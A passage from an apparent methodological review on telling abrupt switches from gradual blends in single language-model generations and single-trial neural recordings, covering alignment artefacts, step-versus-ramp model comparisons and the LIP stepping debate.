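Studies disagree about the shape of the individual curves. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports that token losses were noisy and had no obvious common form in OLMo-2 models trained for the study. Power laws described a substantial fraction of them well, whereas Wang and colleagues rejected power laws for individual tokens. The two studies used different models and data, but the choice of curve may also explain part of the disagreement, because more than one type of curve can fit many noisy declines tolerably well.

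Fitting rival curves to each token would help. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) did this for 25,280 human learning curves with 500 measurements each. A series of power laws fit the curves better than a single one, even after accounting for the extra parameters. Where one power law gave way to the next, performance typically dropped briefly before surpassing its earlier level, a pattern that a sigmoid can't represent.

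Another explanation for the average curve doesn't need a power law in the learning times. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) argues that the softmax and the standard loss function can produce a power law in training even if the data contain none. It reports that the loss of the Pythia models follows a power law with the predicted exponent of one third.

### Training on tokens that are about to be learned

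Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to change the mixture of texts a model was trained on. They estimated the learning times of a billion tokens from a reference run of a 290-million-parameter model, and ranked the training texts by the fraction of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they continued training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked texts and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture.

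So the learning times help identify which texts are useful at a given stage. But the speed-up doesn't require abrupt learning. A text whose loss declines gradually between steps 2,000 and 3,800 is also a good choice for that interval. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss of each whole text and chose the texts with the largest predicted improvement. This method used no sigmoids and gave a similar gain, making training about 1.12 times as fast.

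In an experiment on the synthetic data, moving ten percentage points of the training mixture to examples that the model was about to learn brought it to a target loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times faster. The learning times moved earlier, while the height of the pulses stayed about the same, as expected if the mixture determines when an example is learned but not how abruptly.

### Dating errors make the step wider

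In practice, switch times are estimates. If the estimation errors are independent of the transition's shape, their variance adds to the transition's own variance, just as the variance of the switch times does in the ordinary average. With 2-token transitions and 5-token errors, the aligned average is $\sqrt{4 + 25} \approx 5.4$ tokens wide, compared with 5 for perfectly sharp switches. A constant delay, such as the two extra steps added by a rule that waits for three equal answers, shifts the transition without widening it.

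If the dating errors are independent, the aligned width is an upper limit on the typical width of a single transition. An ordinary width of 20.1 tokens and an aligned width of 5.4 would then rule out transitions that typically last 20 tokens. But the errors often aren't independent, because most rules date a switch by a large rise, and noise can produce one.

### Noise can create a step

Suppose a readout drifts at random through 50 steps, with independent changes that follow a bell curve around zero. There is no real switch, but a researcher who dates the "switch" by the largest single rise will find one in practically every text. The largest of the 50 changes is on average 2.25 standard deviations, so the aligned average jumps by that amount at the alignment point. The other 49 changes average −0.05 standard deviations, because all 50 together average zero. The plot shows a clear step between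 two almost flat stretches.

Averaging more generations doesn't shrink the false step. Its height stays at 2.25 standard deviations, and going from 100 generations to 10,000 only reduces the uncertainty in that height from about 0.05 standard deviations to about 0.005. Longer texts make the step larger, because the expected maximum rises from 2.5 standard deviations for 100 changes to 3.2 for 1,000.

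A gradual blend can look like a switch for the same reason. Suppose the repetition share climbs from 0 to 1 over 50 steps, and the change at each step varies randomly around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The aligned average then jumps by $0.02 + 2.25 \times 0.05 \approx 0.13$ at zero, more than six times the average change.

Sampling noise produces a different shape. If the true share stays at 0.5 and the researcher samples five answers per step, the largest rise in 50 steps averages about 0.7. Aligning examples on that rise gives an average that dips to about 0.16, rises to about 0.84 on the next step and then returns to 0.5. A plot of only the steps just before and after the rise would look like an almost complete switch. The return to 0.5 shows that the rise is an artefact, because after a permanent switch the average would stay at the new level.

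Statisticians call an extreme version of this problem "Einstein from noise". *Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyses a procedure that shifts each observation to match a template as closely as possible, then averages the shifted observations. If the template is a picture of Einstein and the observations are pure noise, the average resembles Einstein. Without the shifts, the average would approach zero. The problem matters in cryo-electron microscopy, where researchers reconstruct molecules from very noisy images. According to *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025), it was prominent in a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule.

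*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) studies a related kind of alignment and finds that the bias persists when the data contain a weak signal. Averaging more observations can make the imposed structure more stable without removing it. When examples are aligned by their best-fitting step, noise alone can produce a step in the average, so that step is weak evidence of a sharp switch until the researcher knows how large a step noise would produce.

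Wang and colleagues partly guard against this in the training study by letting the fitted losses rise as well as fall. If a token's loss only fluctuates, a false rise is as likely as a false fall, so the two cancel in the average pulse. A researcher can do the same with generations by using the time of the largest change in either direction as the switch time. This works less well for a noisy blend that climbs overall, because its largest change is more likely to be upward.

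### Splitting the answers

False jumps due to sampling noise disappear if the researcher estimates the switch time from some answers and averages the others. With ten answers per step, they can use five for each. If the share stays at 0.5 throughout, the first five answers still show a rise of about 0.7 somewhere, but the other five have independent noise and show no jump there on average. If the generation really switches, both sets show the jump.

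Using only half of the answers to date each switch makes the dates less precise. With five answers per step, large jumps are still easy to date, but smaller ones aren't, and the dating errors widen the jump in the aligned average. Swapping the two halves and averaging the two resulting curves recovers some of the curve's lost precision, but doesn't improve the dates.

Splitting doesn't remove fluctuations in the share itself. If the repetition share of one text rises from 0.45 to 0.58 between two steps, both halves of the answers will reflect the rise. The rise is real, but it may just be the largest of many ordinary fluctuations. Splitting also doesn't help with log-odds computed directly from the network, because they contain no sampling noise.

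### Aligning simulated blends

A researcher can simulate blends to measure how large a step ordinary fluctuations would create. They give every simulated generation the observed average curve as its share, add random changes from step to step, and sample as many answers as in the real data. They apply the same dating rule and compare the aligned averages. If the simulated blends jump by 0.13, blends of this kind can't explain a jump of 0.8 in the real generations, but a real jump of 0.15 would be no evidence of a switch.

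The comparison depends on the size and distribution of the simulated fluctuations. If most changes in the real share are tiny and a few are large, simulating them with a bell curve of the same standard deviation will underestimate the false step. Shuffling the observed changes within each text doesn't solve this, because the largest change survives the shuffle and the jump at zero is exactly as high as before. It is better to estimate the fluctuations from parts of the text far from the supposed switch, although the model may fluctuate less there than in the middle of a transition.

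Even a good simulation can rule out only the blends that the researcher simulated. Smith and Ell's comparison with ALCOVE has this limit too, since a different gradual model might fit people's data better.

### Aligning on a phrase in the text

A researcher can avoid selecting on noise by aligning the generations on something other than the readout. In the addition example, they might align on the first appearance of "So the sum is" and average the repetition share around it. The phrase's position doesn't depend on the sampling noise in the share, so the noise can't create a step at zero.

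But a smooth result is hard to interpret. If the switch comes 5 tokens after the phrase in one text and 40 in another, the aligned average is smooth even if every switch is sharp. Aligning to the rats' lever press hid the neural rhythm for the same reason.

Even if the result is sharp, the phrase itself may cause the change in the readout, especially if it contains the answer. Once "So the sum is 95" appears in the text, the model is much more likely to answer 95 when forced to answer, whatever components produce that answer. The researcher also has to choose the phrase in advance, because trying 50 phrases and keeping the one with the sharpest step would select for noise again. Finally, the average leaves out texts without the phrase, although the model may switch mechanisms in them too.

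## Can fitted models tell a step from a ramp?

Noise can create a step in an aligned average. Fitted models offer some protection because they include the noise. A researcher builds one model of the noisy readouts expected if a single generation switches between mechanisms and another of those expected if it blends them, then calculates how probable the observed readouts are under each. Neuroscientists spent years disputing whether certain neurons step or ramp while a monkey makes a decision, and their dispute exposed most of the ways this kind of comparison can go wrong.

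### Three curves for one generation

In the addition example, the data from one generation are the counts $y_t$, the number of answers of 85 among $k$ forced answers at step $t$. If the model answers 85 with probability $s(t)$, then

$$P(y_t \mid s) = \binom{k}{y_t}\, s(t)^{y_t}\,\bigl(1-s(t)\bigr)^{k-y_t}.$$

The rival models share this formula and differ only in the curve $s(t)$, which rises from a low level $a$ to a high level $b$:

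$$\text{step:}\quad s(t) = \begin{cases} a & t < \tau \\ b & t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

$$\text{ramp:}\quad s(t) = \min\bigl(b,\; a + v\,\max(0,\, t - r)\bigr)$$

$$\text{sigmoid:}\quad s(t) = a + \frac{b-a}{1+e^{-(t-\tau)/w}}$$

The ramp stays at $a$ until step $r$, then climbs with slope $v$ until it reaches $b$. The sigmoid is the curve already used to date switches, with its steepness written as $1/w$. It becomes a step as the width $w$ shrinks to 0, and its visible part is almost a straight line when $w$ is large compared with the length of the text. A researcher can therefore estimate $w$ instead of choosing between a step and a straight line. Very small widths all give the same values at whole-numbered steps, so the data can only set an upper limit on the width of a sharp switch.

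### Summing over unknown times

As in the change-point calculation, the likelihood of the step model is an average over all possible switch times:

$$L_{\text{step}} = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau) \prod_t P(y_t \mid s_\tau).$$

The ramp needs the same sum over its start $r$ and its slope.

The two series of counts from the change-point example show what this gives. Suppose the levels are 0.1 and 0.9, and the transition takes one, two, four or eight steps and begins after any of the first nine steps with equal probability. Each entry below is a likelihood relative to that of a one-step transition:

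| Steps the transition takes | Counts 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 4, 5 | Counts 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 140 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 1,200 |

The first series makes an eight-step ramp very unlikely, but it can't show whether the transition took one step or two. The second series favoured a change point by 100 to 1 when the only alternative was no change. A model comparison ranks only the models included in it, so this result didn't rule out a ramp. When a slow ramp is compared with a step, the series favours the ramp by 1,200 to 1.

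### Sharing information between generations

Combining many generations can distinguish a step from a ramp even when a single generation can't. If 20 generations each gave the ratios in the first column and all transitions had the same length, the combined ratio for four steps would be $0.30^{20}$, or about 1 in 30 billion. For two steps it would be $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, which is still too close to 1 to distinguish them.

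Transitions in different texts need not have the same length. A hierarchical model gives every generation its own switch time and width, but assumes that these values come from shared distributions, which it estimates at the same time. Noisy generations then borrow information from clear ones. Suppose the transitions typically last 2 steps with a standard deviation of 1, and one noisy generation on its own suggests 8 steps with an error of 4. With bell curves for both, the combined estimate weights each value by its inverse variance:

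$$\frac{8/16 + 2/1}{1/16 + 1/1} \approx 2.4 .$$

This correction is sensible if the noisy generation switches like the others, but if it is one of a few real blends, the fitted model wrongly makes it look like a switch.

A mixture model avoids this by allowing two kinds of generation. With $\pi$ as the proportion of switchers, the likelihood of generation $i$ is

$$L_i = \pi\, L_{i,\text{step}} + (1-\pi)\, L_{i,\text{ramp}} .$$

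A standard way to estimate $\pi$ is to start with a guess, calculate the probability that each generation is a switcher, and use the average as the next guess. Suppose 80 of 100 generations have the first series of counts and 20 have the second, and the two models being compared are a one-step transition and an eight-step ramp. If the initial guess is 0.5, the estimate is 0.795 after the first round and settles at 0.80 with further rounds.

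With weak data, this estimate differs from a simple count of which model fits better. Suppose the evidence in each generation favours one model by 2 to 1, and 60 of 100 generations favour a step. If the models are right, a third of the real switchers will look like blends by chance, and a third of the real blends will look like switchers. The proportion of switchers that best explains the 60 is 0.8, because $0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6$. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.15.

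A researcher can compare whole models by fitting each one to most of the generations and calculating the log-likelihood of the rest, so that extra flexibility helps only if it improves predictions. The researcher still has to sum over the switch times of the held-out generations, using the distribution estimated from the others. Log-likelihoods that use the natural logarithm are measured in nats, and the likelihood ratio of 160 to 1 between the step and the eight-step ramp in the first series is a difference of 5.1 nats. Holding out all texts from a prompt together is safest, since they may switch at similar times.

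### Hidden states

A single step can't describe a generation that goes back to adding. A hidden Markov model can. It assumes that every step of the text is in one of several hidden states, that the state determines the distribution of the readout, and that the state changes with fixed probabilities. Itkin's chain of faithful and hallucinated tokens has the same form, except that annotators had labelled the states. Let $q$ be the probability of moving from addition (A) to repetition (B) and $u$ the probability of moving back. Write $f_t(B)$ for the joint probability of the readouts up to step $t$ and of being in state B at that step. Then

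$$f_t(B) = P(y_t \mid B)\,\bigl[\,q\, f_{t-1}(A) + (1-u)\, f_{t-1}(B)\,\bigr],$$

and $f_t(A)$ follows in the same way. The two values at the last step add up to the likelihood. Ten steps allow 1,024 sequences of two states, and this calculation sums over all of them with two updates per step. Setting $u$ to 0 gives the single permanent switch.

The model also returns the probability of each state at each step. Because it excludes blends, a probability of 0.5 means that the data leave the state uncertain, not that the generation relies half on addition and half on repetition.

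A hidden Markov model with enough states can approximate a ramp with a series of steps. For the slowly rising series of counts, the log-likelihood (without the binomial coefficients) is −31.6 for the best single step and −25.1 for the best eight-step ramp. A three-level staircase at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 reaches −25.8, nearly matching the ramp. A fit with several states is therefore weak evidence that discrete states exist.

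A switching linear model allows movement within each state. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied one to reasoning texts. They recorded the final-layer activations $h_t$ after each sentence in about 9,800 texts from eight language models, which gave roughly 40,000 transitions between sentences. In their model, one of four hidden regimes $z$ determines how the activations change:

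$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\bigl(M_z V^{\top} h_t + b_z\bigr) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The matrix $V$ selects 40 directions that capture about half of the variance in the activations. $M_z$ and $b_z$ define the linear rule for each regime, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. A single linear rule for all sentences explained about 51 per cent of the variance in the next activations. Its prediction errors fell into several clusters, which motivated the regimes. The switching model explained about 68 per cent of the variance on texts not used to fit it.

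The improvement is good evidence against a single linear rule, but weak evidence of abrupt switching. A nonlinear rule that changes smoothly with the activations might predict just as well, and Carson and Reisizadeh's main comparison doesn't include one. They also discarded small transitions before fitting, and a gradual process would consist largely of small transitions. Their predictions average the four rules, weighted by the probability of each regime, so they could be accurate even if several rules applied at once. And because the corpus combines several models and benchmarks, some of the clusters may separate models or types of question rather than phases of one text.

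### Dynamic averaging

A model with a continuous weight can represent switches and blends alike. Glynn, Tokdar and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing second order stochasticity of neural spiking under stimuli-bundle exposure*, developed one for neurons that respond to two sounds at once. They first measured the neuron's firing rate over time for each sound alone, $\lambda_A(t)$ and $\lambda_B(t)$. When both sounds play, the rate in trial $j$ is

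$$\lambda_j(t) = \alpha_j(t)\,\lambda_A(t) + \bigl(1-\alpha_j(t)\bigr)\,\lambda_B(t).$$

The weight curve $\alpha_j(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and differs between trials. If it stays near 0 in some trials and near 1 in others, the neuron responds to one sound per trial. If it moves back and forth between 0 and 1, the neuron alternates between the sounds within a trial. If it stays in between, the firing rate is itself intermediate. Three neurons from the inferior colliculus, part of the auditory pathway, seemed to show one pattern each.

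Each trial provides only one noisy recording from which to estimate a whole curve, so Glynn and colleagues used a hierarchical model. They describe each curve by its average level, range and waviness, and let trials with similar values form clusters. They use clusters because a prior with a single bell-shaped distribution of curves could hide the pattern they were looking for. Suppose the weight is about 0.9 throughout half of the trials and about 0.1 throughout the others. A model with a single distribution would fit these trials well, but would predict future weights anywhere between the extremes, with no concentration at 0.1 or 0.9.

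The weight plays the same role as the mechanism share. To use the method on the addition example, a researcher would need to measure the readout under each mechanism alone, for instance by hiding the written sum from the network to force addition and hiding 36 and 59 to force repetition. These measurements define what weights of 0 and 1 mean, which the fitted levels $a$ and $b$ don't. However, hiding part of the text may have other effects.

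### Do neurons in the parietal cortex step or ramp?

Each neuron of a certain type in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fires when a monkey plans an eye movement to a particular place, called the neuron's response field. In a common experiment, the monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over trials, the firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses the target in the response field and down before it chooses the other. Stronger motion makes the ramps steeper. Researchers had widely taken these ramps as a direct view of the brain accumulating evidence.

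Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested whether the ramps were an artefact of averaging. They selected 40 neurons whose average responses ramped and fitted two models to the individual trials. In the stepping model, the firing rate jumps once, at a random time, from an initial level to a higher or lower one. In the ramping model, the rate follows a random walk with constant drift and stops if it reaches an upper bound. The strength of the motion sets the timing and direction of the jump in the stepping model and the drift in the ramping model. Both models assume Poisson spiking, meaning that spikes occur independently given the current rate.

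The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons on the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures fit with a penalty for complexity. A DIC difference above 10 is commonly treated as strong support, and by that standard there was strong support for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six. The stepping model also explained 94 per cent of the variation in the average firing rate, compared with 78 per cent for the ramping model.

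The models also differed in how well they predicted the variance of spike counts across trials. The stepping model explained 40 per cent of the variation in that variance. The ramping model scored −49 per cent, which is worse than predicting the same variance everywhere. Latimer and colleagues counted this against ramping, but it could equally have reflected a flaw in their particular ramping model.

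### A ramp without a lower limit

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, objected that the comparison gave the stepping model more freedom, because its steps could occur at any time while the random walk had to start at the same time in every trial. They estimated from the monkey's accuracy that it used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion, which lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If the monkey began using the motion at a different moment in each trial, a short ramp would look more like a late step than like a ramp from the start.

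The same thing happens in the addition example. Take the counts 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 4, which a four-step climb beginning after step 5 could easily produce. With levels of 0.1 and 0.9 as before, the models score as follows:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Four-step ramp, unknown start | −21.7 |
| Step, unknown switch time | −24.9 |
| Ramp of one, two, four or eight steps, starting after step 1 | −26.1 |
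| Four-step ramp, starting after step 1 | −42.2 |

The step fits better than both ramps with a fixed start, but 3.2 nats worse than a ramp that can start at any time. The fixed ramps fit worse than the step because of their timing, so this result is not evidence that the change is sudden.

Shadlen and colleagues also cited experiments in which monkeys respond as soon as they have decided. In these, firing rates don't stay at a neutral level until the end of slow decisions. In other experiments, a sequence of shapes provides the evidence, and the firing rate changes by a graded amount after each shape. The average effect is no smaller for later shapes, although it should be if each neuron stepped only once, because the neuron would often have stepped already.

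Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016) that other tasks and possible extensions of the models were beside the point of their original report, which had compared two standard models. That is a fair defence of the statistical result, but it does little to support the broader conclusion that LIP neurons step.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, then identified a more specific fault in the ramping model, which had an upper bound but no lower one. When motion pointed away from the response field, the random walk kept falling, and the model converted all negative values into a firing rate close to zero. Real neurons settled at about 10 spikes per second. The stepping model could fit this rate because its lower level could take any value.

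A few late spikes can decide such a comparison. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for the last half-second of a trial, and the model predicts 0.1. Each of the five expected spikes lowers the log-likelihood by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats relative to the correct rate. The low prediction fits the silent moments better, which recovers about 5 nats and leaves a net loss of about 18 nats in a single trial. To reduce this loss, the fit will make the downward ramp too shallow, which misrepresents the early part of the trial.

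Zylberberg and Shadlen checked their diagnosis with simulations. When they simulated neurons from the original ramping model and fitted both models, the comparison favoured ramping in all data sets but one. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated firing rates, it strongly favoured stepping, although every simulated neuron still ramped. The original study had run the first kind of recovery test, and the ramping model passed because the simulated neurons never fired the late spikes that would have exposed the fault.

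The real data also fitted this explanation. Five of the nine neurons whose estimated lower level was below 2 spikes per second favoured ramping, compared with only four of the other 31. Zylberberg and Shadlen also removed spikes at random from 16 neurons in a separate experiment to reduce their lower level, and the number favouring ramping rose from four to eight.

Latimer, Huk and Pillow (2017), in *No cause for pause*, repeated the comparison with a ramp that could level off above zero, and each model fit roughly half of the neurons better. They maintained that their original conclusions still held, because stepping did better when they used only an early part of each trial, and many of the neurons whose better-fitting model changed had not shown a classic ramp in their averages anyway. But the fall from 31 of 40 neurons to about half is large for one added parameter, and it suggests that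 the original result depended more on the form of the ramp model than on the neurons.

Real neurons don't fire exactly like a Poisson process, so the models' assumptions about spike noise also needed checking. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019) allowed other kinds of noise in both models and found that the stepping model fit more neurons better. It then extended the ramping model and concluded that both stepping and nonlinear ramping underlie the responses.

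The choice of noise model can reverse the conclusion because it determines how improbable a large change is. Suppose a blend drifts from step to step, and one change is five standard deviations from the average. A bell curve gives that change a density about 400 times lower than a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, with the same standard deviation. For a change of half a standard deviation, the two densities are almost equal. A researcher who assumes a bell curve may therefore conclude from one unusual change that the generation switched, when it only drifts unevenly.

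### Dopamine signals in mice

*Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity* (Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in mice that had to wait after a cue, usually for 3.3 seconds, before licking for juice. On average, the activity of dopamine neurons ramped up until the lick, and ramped faster before early licks. Hierarchical Bayesian fits to single trials were inconclusive, with a step fitting about half of the trials better and a straight ramp fitting the other half better. The researchers also noted a suggestion from the LIP debate that the choice of sampling distribution can reverse the classification of simulated data whose true model is known.

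An even split could mean that half of the trials contain a step, but it would also result if single trials were too noisy to classify. So Hamilos and colleagues ran three more tests on data from 12 mice.

- They recorded when the signal crossed a low, a middle and a high threshold, and related each crossing time to the time of the lick. A step crosses all thresholds at once, so the slope of the relationship should be the same for each. The slopes were 0.46, 0.70 and 0.82, as expected if the signal climbs.
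- They aligned the trials on their best-fitting steps. The average showed a brief spike on top of a ramp and no lasting change of level. Measurements of movement had a small bump at the same moment, so the supposed steps were probably movement artefacts.
- They calculated the variance across trials with similar lick times. With steps, it should peak when half of the trials have stepped. Instead, it fell steadily and was lowest at the lick.

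These tests are more convincing than the fits because each measures something that should differ between a step and a ramp, whatever the exact shape of the curve. But they apply to the combined fluorescence of many dopamine neurons, which the light sensor collected at once. If each neuron stepped at a different time, their sum could still climb gradually in a single trial.

### Averaging over components

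Latimer and colleagues raised this possibility for LIP in 2015. A population of neurons can ramp within one trial even if each neuron steps, as long as they step at different times. Language models have the same problem. The log-odds of an answer are a sum of contributions from many attention heads and other components, so a gradual rise in one generation could consist of sharp changes in individual heads at different tokens. Whether that counts as a blend depends on where the researcher draws the boundary between mechanisms.

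Lee, Tsunada and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, simulated a circuit that stores accumulated evidence as the location of a group of active cells. A second set of neurons reads out this location. Their combined activity ramps, but individually some look like steppers and others like rampers. So finding both types of neuron, or both types of attention head, doesn't imply two mechanisms. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that the brain makes decisions with such a circuit.

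Recording many neurons during the same decision provides more data per trial. This was hard in LIP because, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains, neurons with the same response field don't lie next to each other. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used high-density probes to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once in eight sessions with two monkeys. They combined the neurons' activity into one weighted sum. In single trials, this sum wandered like a random walk with drift.

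They also tested for two statistical properties of a random walk in 5,927 trials with little or no net motion. The variance across trials should grow with time, and the correlation between the values at two times should depend on both times in a specific way. The data agreed well with both predictions. In their commentary *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) describe the result as further evidence for this type of accumulation.

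Taken alone, the two properties don't exclude steps. Suppose each neuron jumps once, at a random time $\tau$, by +1 or −1 with equal probability. For an earlier time $t$ and a later time $u$, the product of the two values is 1 if the neuron has jumped by $t$ and 0 otherwise. The covariance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x(t), x(u)) = P(\tau \le t).$$

If the jump times are spread evenly, this grows in proportion to $t$, exactly as in a random walk. If many such neurons jump independently, their sum has the same correlations and also wanders. In the addition example, the covariance could separate sharp switches from a common blend because a common blend doesn't vary between generations, but a random walk does. Latimer, Huk and Pillow similarly found that a test based on response covariance didn't reliably distinguish steps from ramps in their data. Steinemann and colleagues show that the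 population signal develops gradually in single decisions, but it is less certain whether each neuron's activity does.

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, avoided a choice between two fixed models. They assumed that a hidden decision variable $x$ moves like a ball on a landscape $\Phi(x)$, with random pushes, and estimated the shape of the landscape from the spikes:

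$$\dot x = -D\,\frac{d\Phi}{dx} + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t).$$

Here $D$ sets the strength of the noise $\xi$. An even slope produces a noisy ramp, while two valleys separated by a ridge produce long waits and quick jumps. The method also estimates how each neuron's firing rate depends on $x$, so a rate that levels off needn't count as evidence for a step. It recovered the correct dynamics from synthetic data, and the researchers also checked it on recordings where they had established the ground truth by stimulating neurons with light.

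The recordings came from the dorsal premotor cortex of two monkeys that judged the main colour of a checkerboard. The fits succeeded for 184 of 216 neurons. For most of them, the landscape had a nearly straight slope towards the correct choice and a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. Correct decisions developed smoothly, while the variable had to cross the barrier to reach an error. Neither the original step nor ramp model describes this, and comparing the two could not have revealed it. The result doesn't settle the LIP question, because the brain area and the task were both different.

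### Matched comparisons and recovery tests

In the LIP dispute, the conclusion changed when the ramp model gained a freedom that the step model already had. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) gives the competing models equal freedom from the start. The comparison is between responses to a faint stimulus that vary smoothly from trial to trial and responses that fall into two states, as one theory of consciousness predicts for the brain. It concerns the spread across trials, not the shape of a change over time, but the statistical problem is similar. In van Rooyen's "matched comparison", both the graded and the two-state models allow each trial's response to vary in delay and size, so neither can fit better simply because real responses vary in these ways.

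On simulated brain recordings, the matched comparison never found two states in the graded settings, and it found them in 49 of the 50 data sets that had two states. On 100 data sets resampled from real recordings, it reported two states in 12 of them, although van Rooyen's own criterion allowed at most one. The true model behind real recordings is unknown, so these 12 may not all be errors, but good results on artificial noise don't guarantee good results on real noise.

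A second set of simulations imitated measurements from a language model that reads clues about an unnamed concept. The original human test assumes that all concepts need the same number of clues before the response rises. If some need more than others, the responses at a given number of clues split into high and low groups, which looks like two states. Unchanged, the test wrongly reported two states in 989 of 12,000 graded data sets, and in 651 of 1,000 where the concepts differed most. A version adapted to these differences made no such errors and detected 599 of 600 two-state data sets, though all 600 were easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were too narrow in half of the graded settings, so van Rooyen doesn't yet consider it ready for a confirmatory test.

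The equivalent for single generations is to give the step and ramp models the same unknown timing, free levels before and after the transition, slow drift in the readout and noise distribution. The models then differ only in how long the transition takes. If easy sums switch earlier than hard ones, both models should allow for that.

A recovery test shows how reliable the model comparison is. The researcher simulates generations from the fitted step model and from the fitted ramp model, with as many prompts, steps and answers as in the real data, then fits both models to each simulated dataset. A table of true against selected models gives the error rates. According to Poublan-Couzardot, Lecaignard and colleagues (2023), small samples make the selection random, while a weak signal makes it consistently favour the wrong model. Repeated analyses can therefore agree on the wrong model if the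 readout is very noisy.

The simulations also have to resemble the real data in ways that neither model was designed to capture. For language model generations, they have to include readouts that level off below 1, occasional outliers, texts of different lengths and answers that change before they settle. A quick first check is to compare the simulated variance at each step with the real variance. The original ramping model failed this check in 2015.

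## Do individual language model generations settle on an answer abruptly?

Generations from at least one model solving math problems usually seem to settle on an answer abruptly. When the model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, its confidence in that answer stays low for a long stretch, then rises mostly within one or a few sentences. The evidence for other models and tasks is weaker, because most studies report when texts settle or how an average changes, and few examine the shape of the rise in a single text. All of the studies track the model's preferred answer, so they can't show whether the mechanism behind it switched.

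### One rise stands out

Scalena and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of single texts. They tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, on four collections of problems. MATH-500 and AIME 2025 contain competition mathematics, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. After each sentence, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$. They then rescaled it:

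$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i - p_0}{p_n - p_0}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the confidence without any reasoning and $p_n$ is the confidence after all $n$ sentences, so every text starts at 0 and ends at 1.

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a histogram of these values over all sentences has two tall peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. The largest rise in a text is a median of 4.6 times the second-largest, based on 3,119 texts (the 95 per cent interval for the median is 4.3 to 4.9).

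Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Its position depends mainly on the model. Gemma often reaches it after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between $p_0$ and $p_n$ in all the texts they analysed.

The paper defines confidence in two ways. The main text uses the probability of whichever answer is leading, and an appendix uses the probability of the first token of the model's eventual answer. The two measures agree once the model has settled, but a confident guess that differs from the eventual answer raises only the first.

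### What ratio would a gradual climb give?

Even a text that settles gradually has a largest rise, so the ratio of 4.6 needs to be compared with the ratio for such texts. Scalena and colleagues don't report that comparison, but simple calculations show roughly what a ratio of 4.6 rules out.

Ordinary gradual climbs can't explain the result. If the confidence never falls and its total rise is divided at random among 20 sentences, the largest rise is typically 1.3 times the second-largest, and fewer than one text in a thousand has a ratio of 4.6 or more. With more sentences, the typical ratio is closer to 1. A steady climb in log-odds of 1 per sentence gives a ratio between 1 and 1.3.

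Partly gradual climbs can produce this ratio. If one of 20 sentences contributes 45 per cent of the total rise and the other 19 share the rest at random, the ratio is typically 4.6. In a text of 50 sentences, one sentence needs to contribute only about 29 per cent for the same ratio. The ratio alone therefore doesn't rule out that most of the climb is gradual.

The histogram makes this less likely, because such texts would spend many sentences at intermediate confidence, where the histogram has few values. The histogram alone would be weak evidence, since a slow, steady drift in log-odds also produces two peaks when the probability saturates. But that drift would give a ratio near 1. Together, the histogram and the ratio are fairly good evidence that gpt-oss-20b usually gains most of its confidence within a few sentences on the MATH-500 problems that the study kept.

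The fraction of the total rise that happens in the boundary sentence would be a more direct measure, but the paper doesn't give it. The code and data are public, so others could calculate it. They could also fit the step, ramp and sigmoid models to each text, preferably using log-odds.

For the other two models, the main evidence of a sharp rise is an aligned average. Scalena and colleagues stretched the texts so that their starts, boundaries and ends lined up, then plotted the average probability of the answers. The probability of the final answer rises steeply at the boundary in all three models, which they take as confirmation of an abrupt shift. But they placed each boundary where confidence rises most, and aligning texts on their largest rise creates a step in the average even if the readout only fluctuates. Confirming an abrupt shift would require comparing the plot with one made from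 simulated texts in which confidence rises gradually.

The sentence-level resolution also limits what "abrupt" can mean here. A sentence may contain dozens of tokens, and a gradual climb within one sentence would look like a single jump.

### The excluded texts

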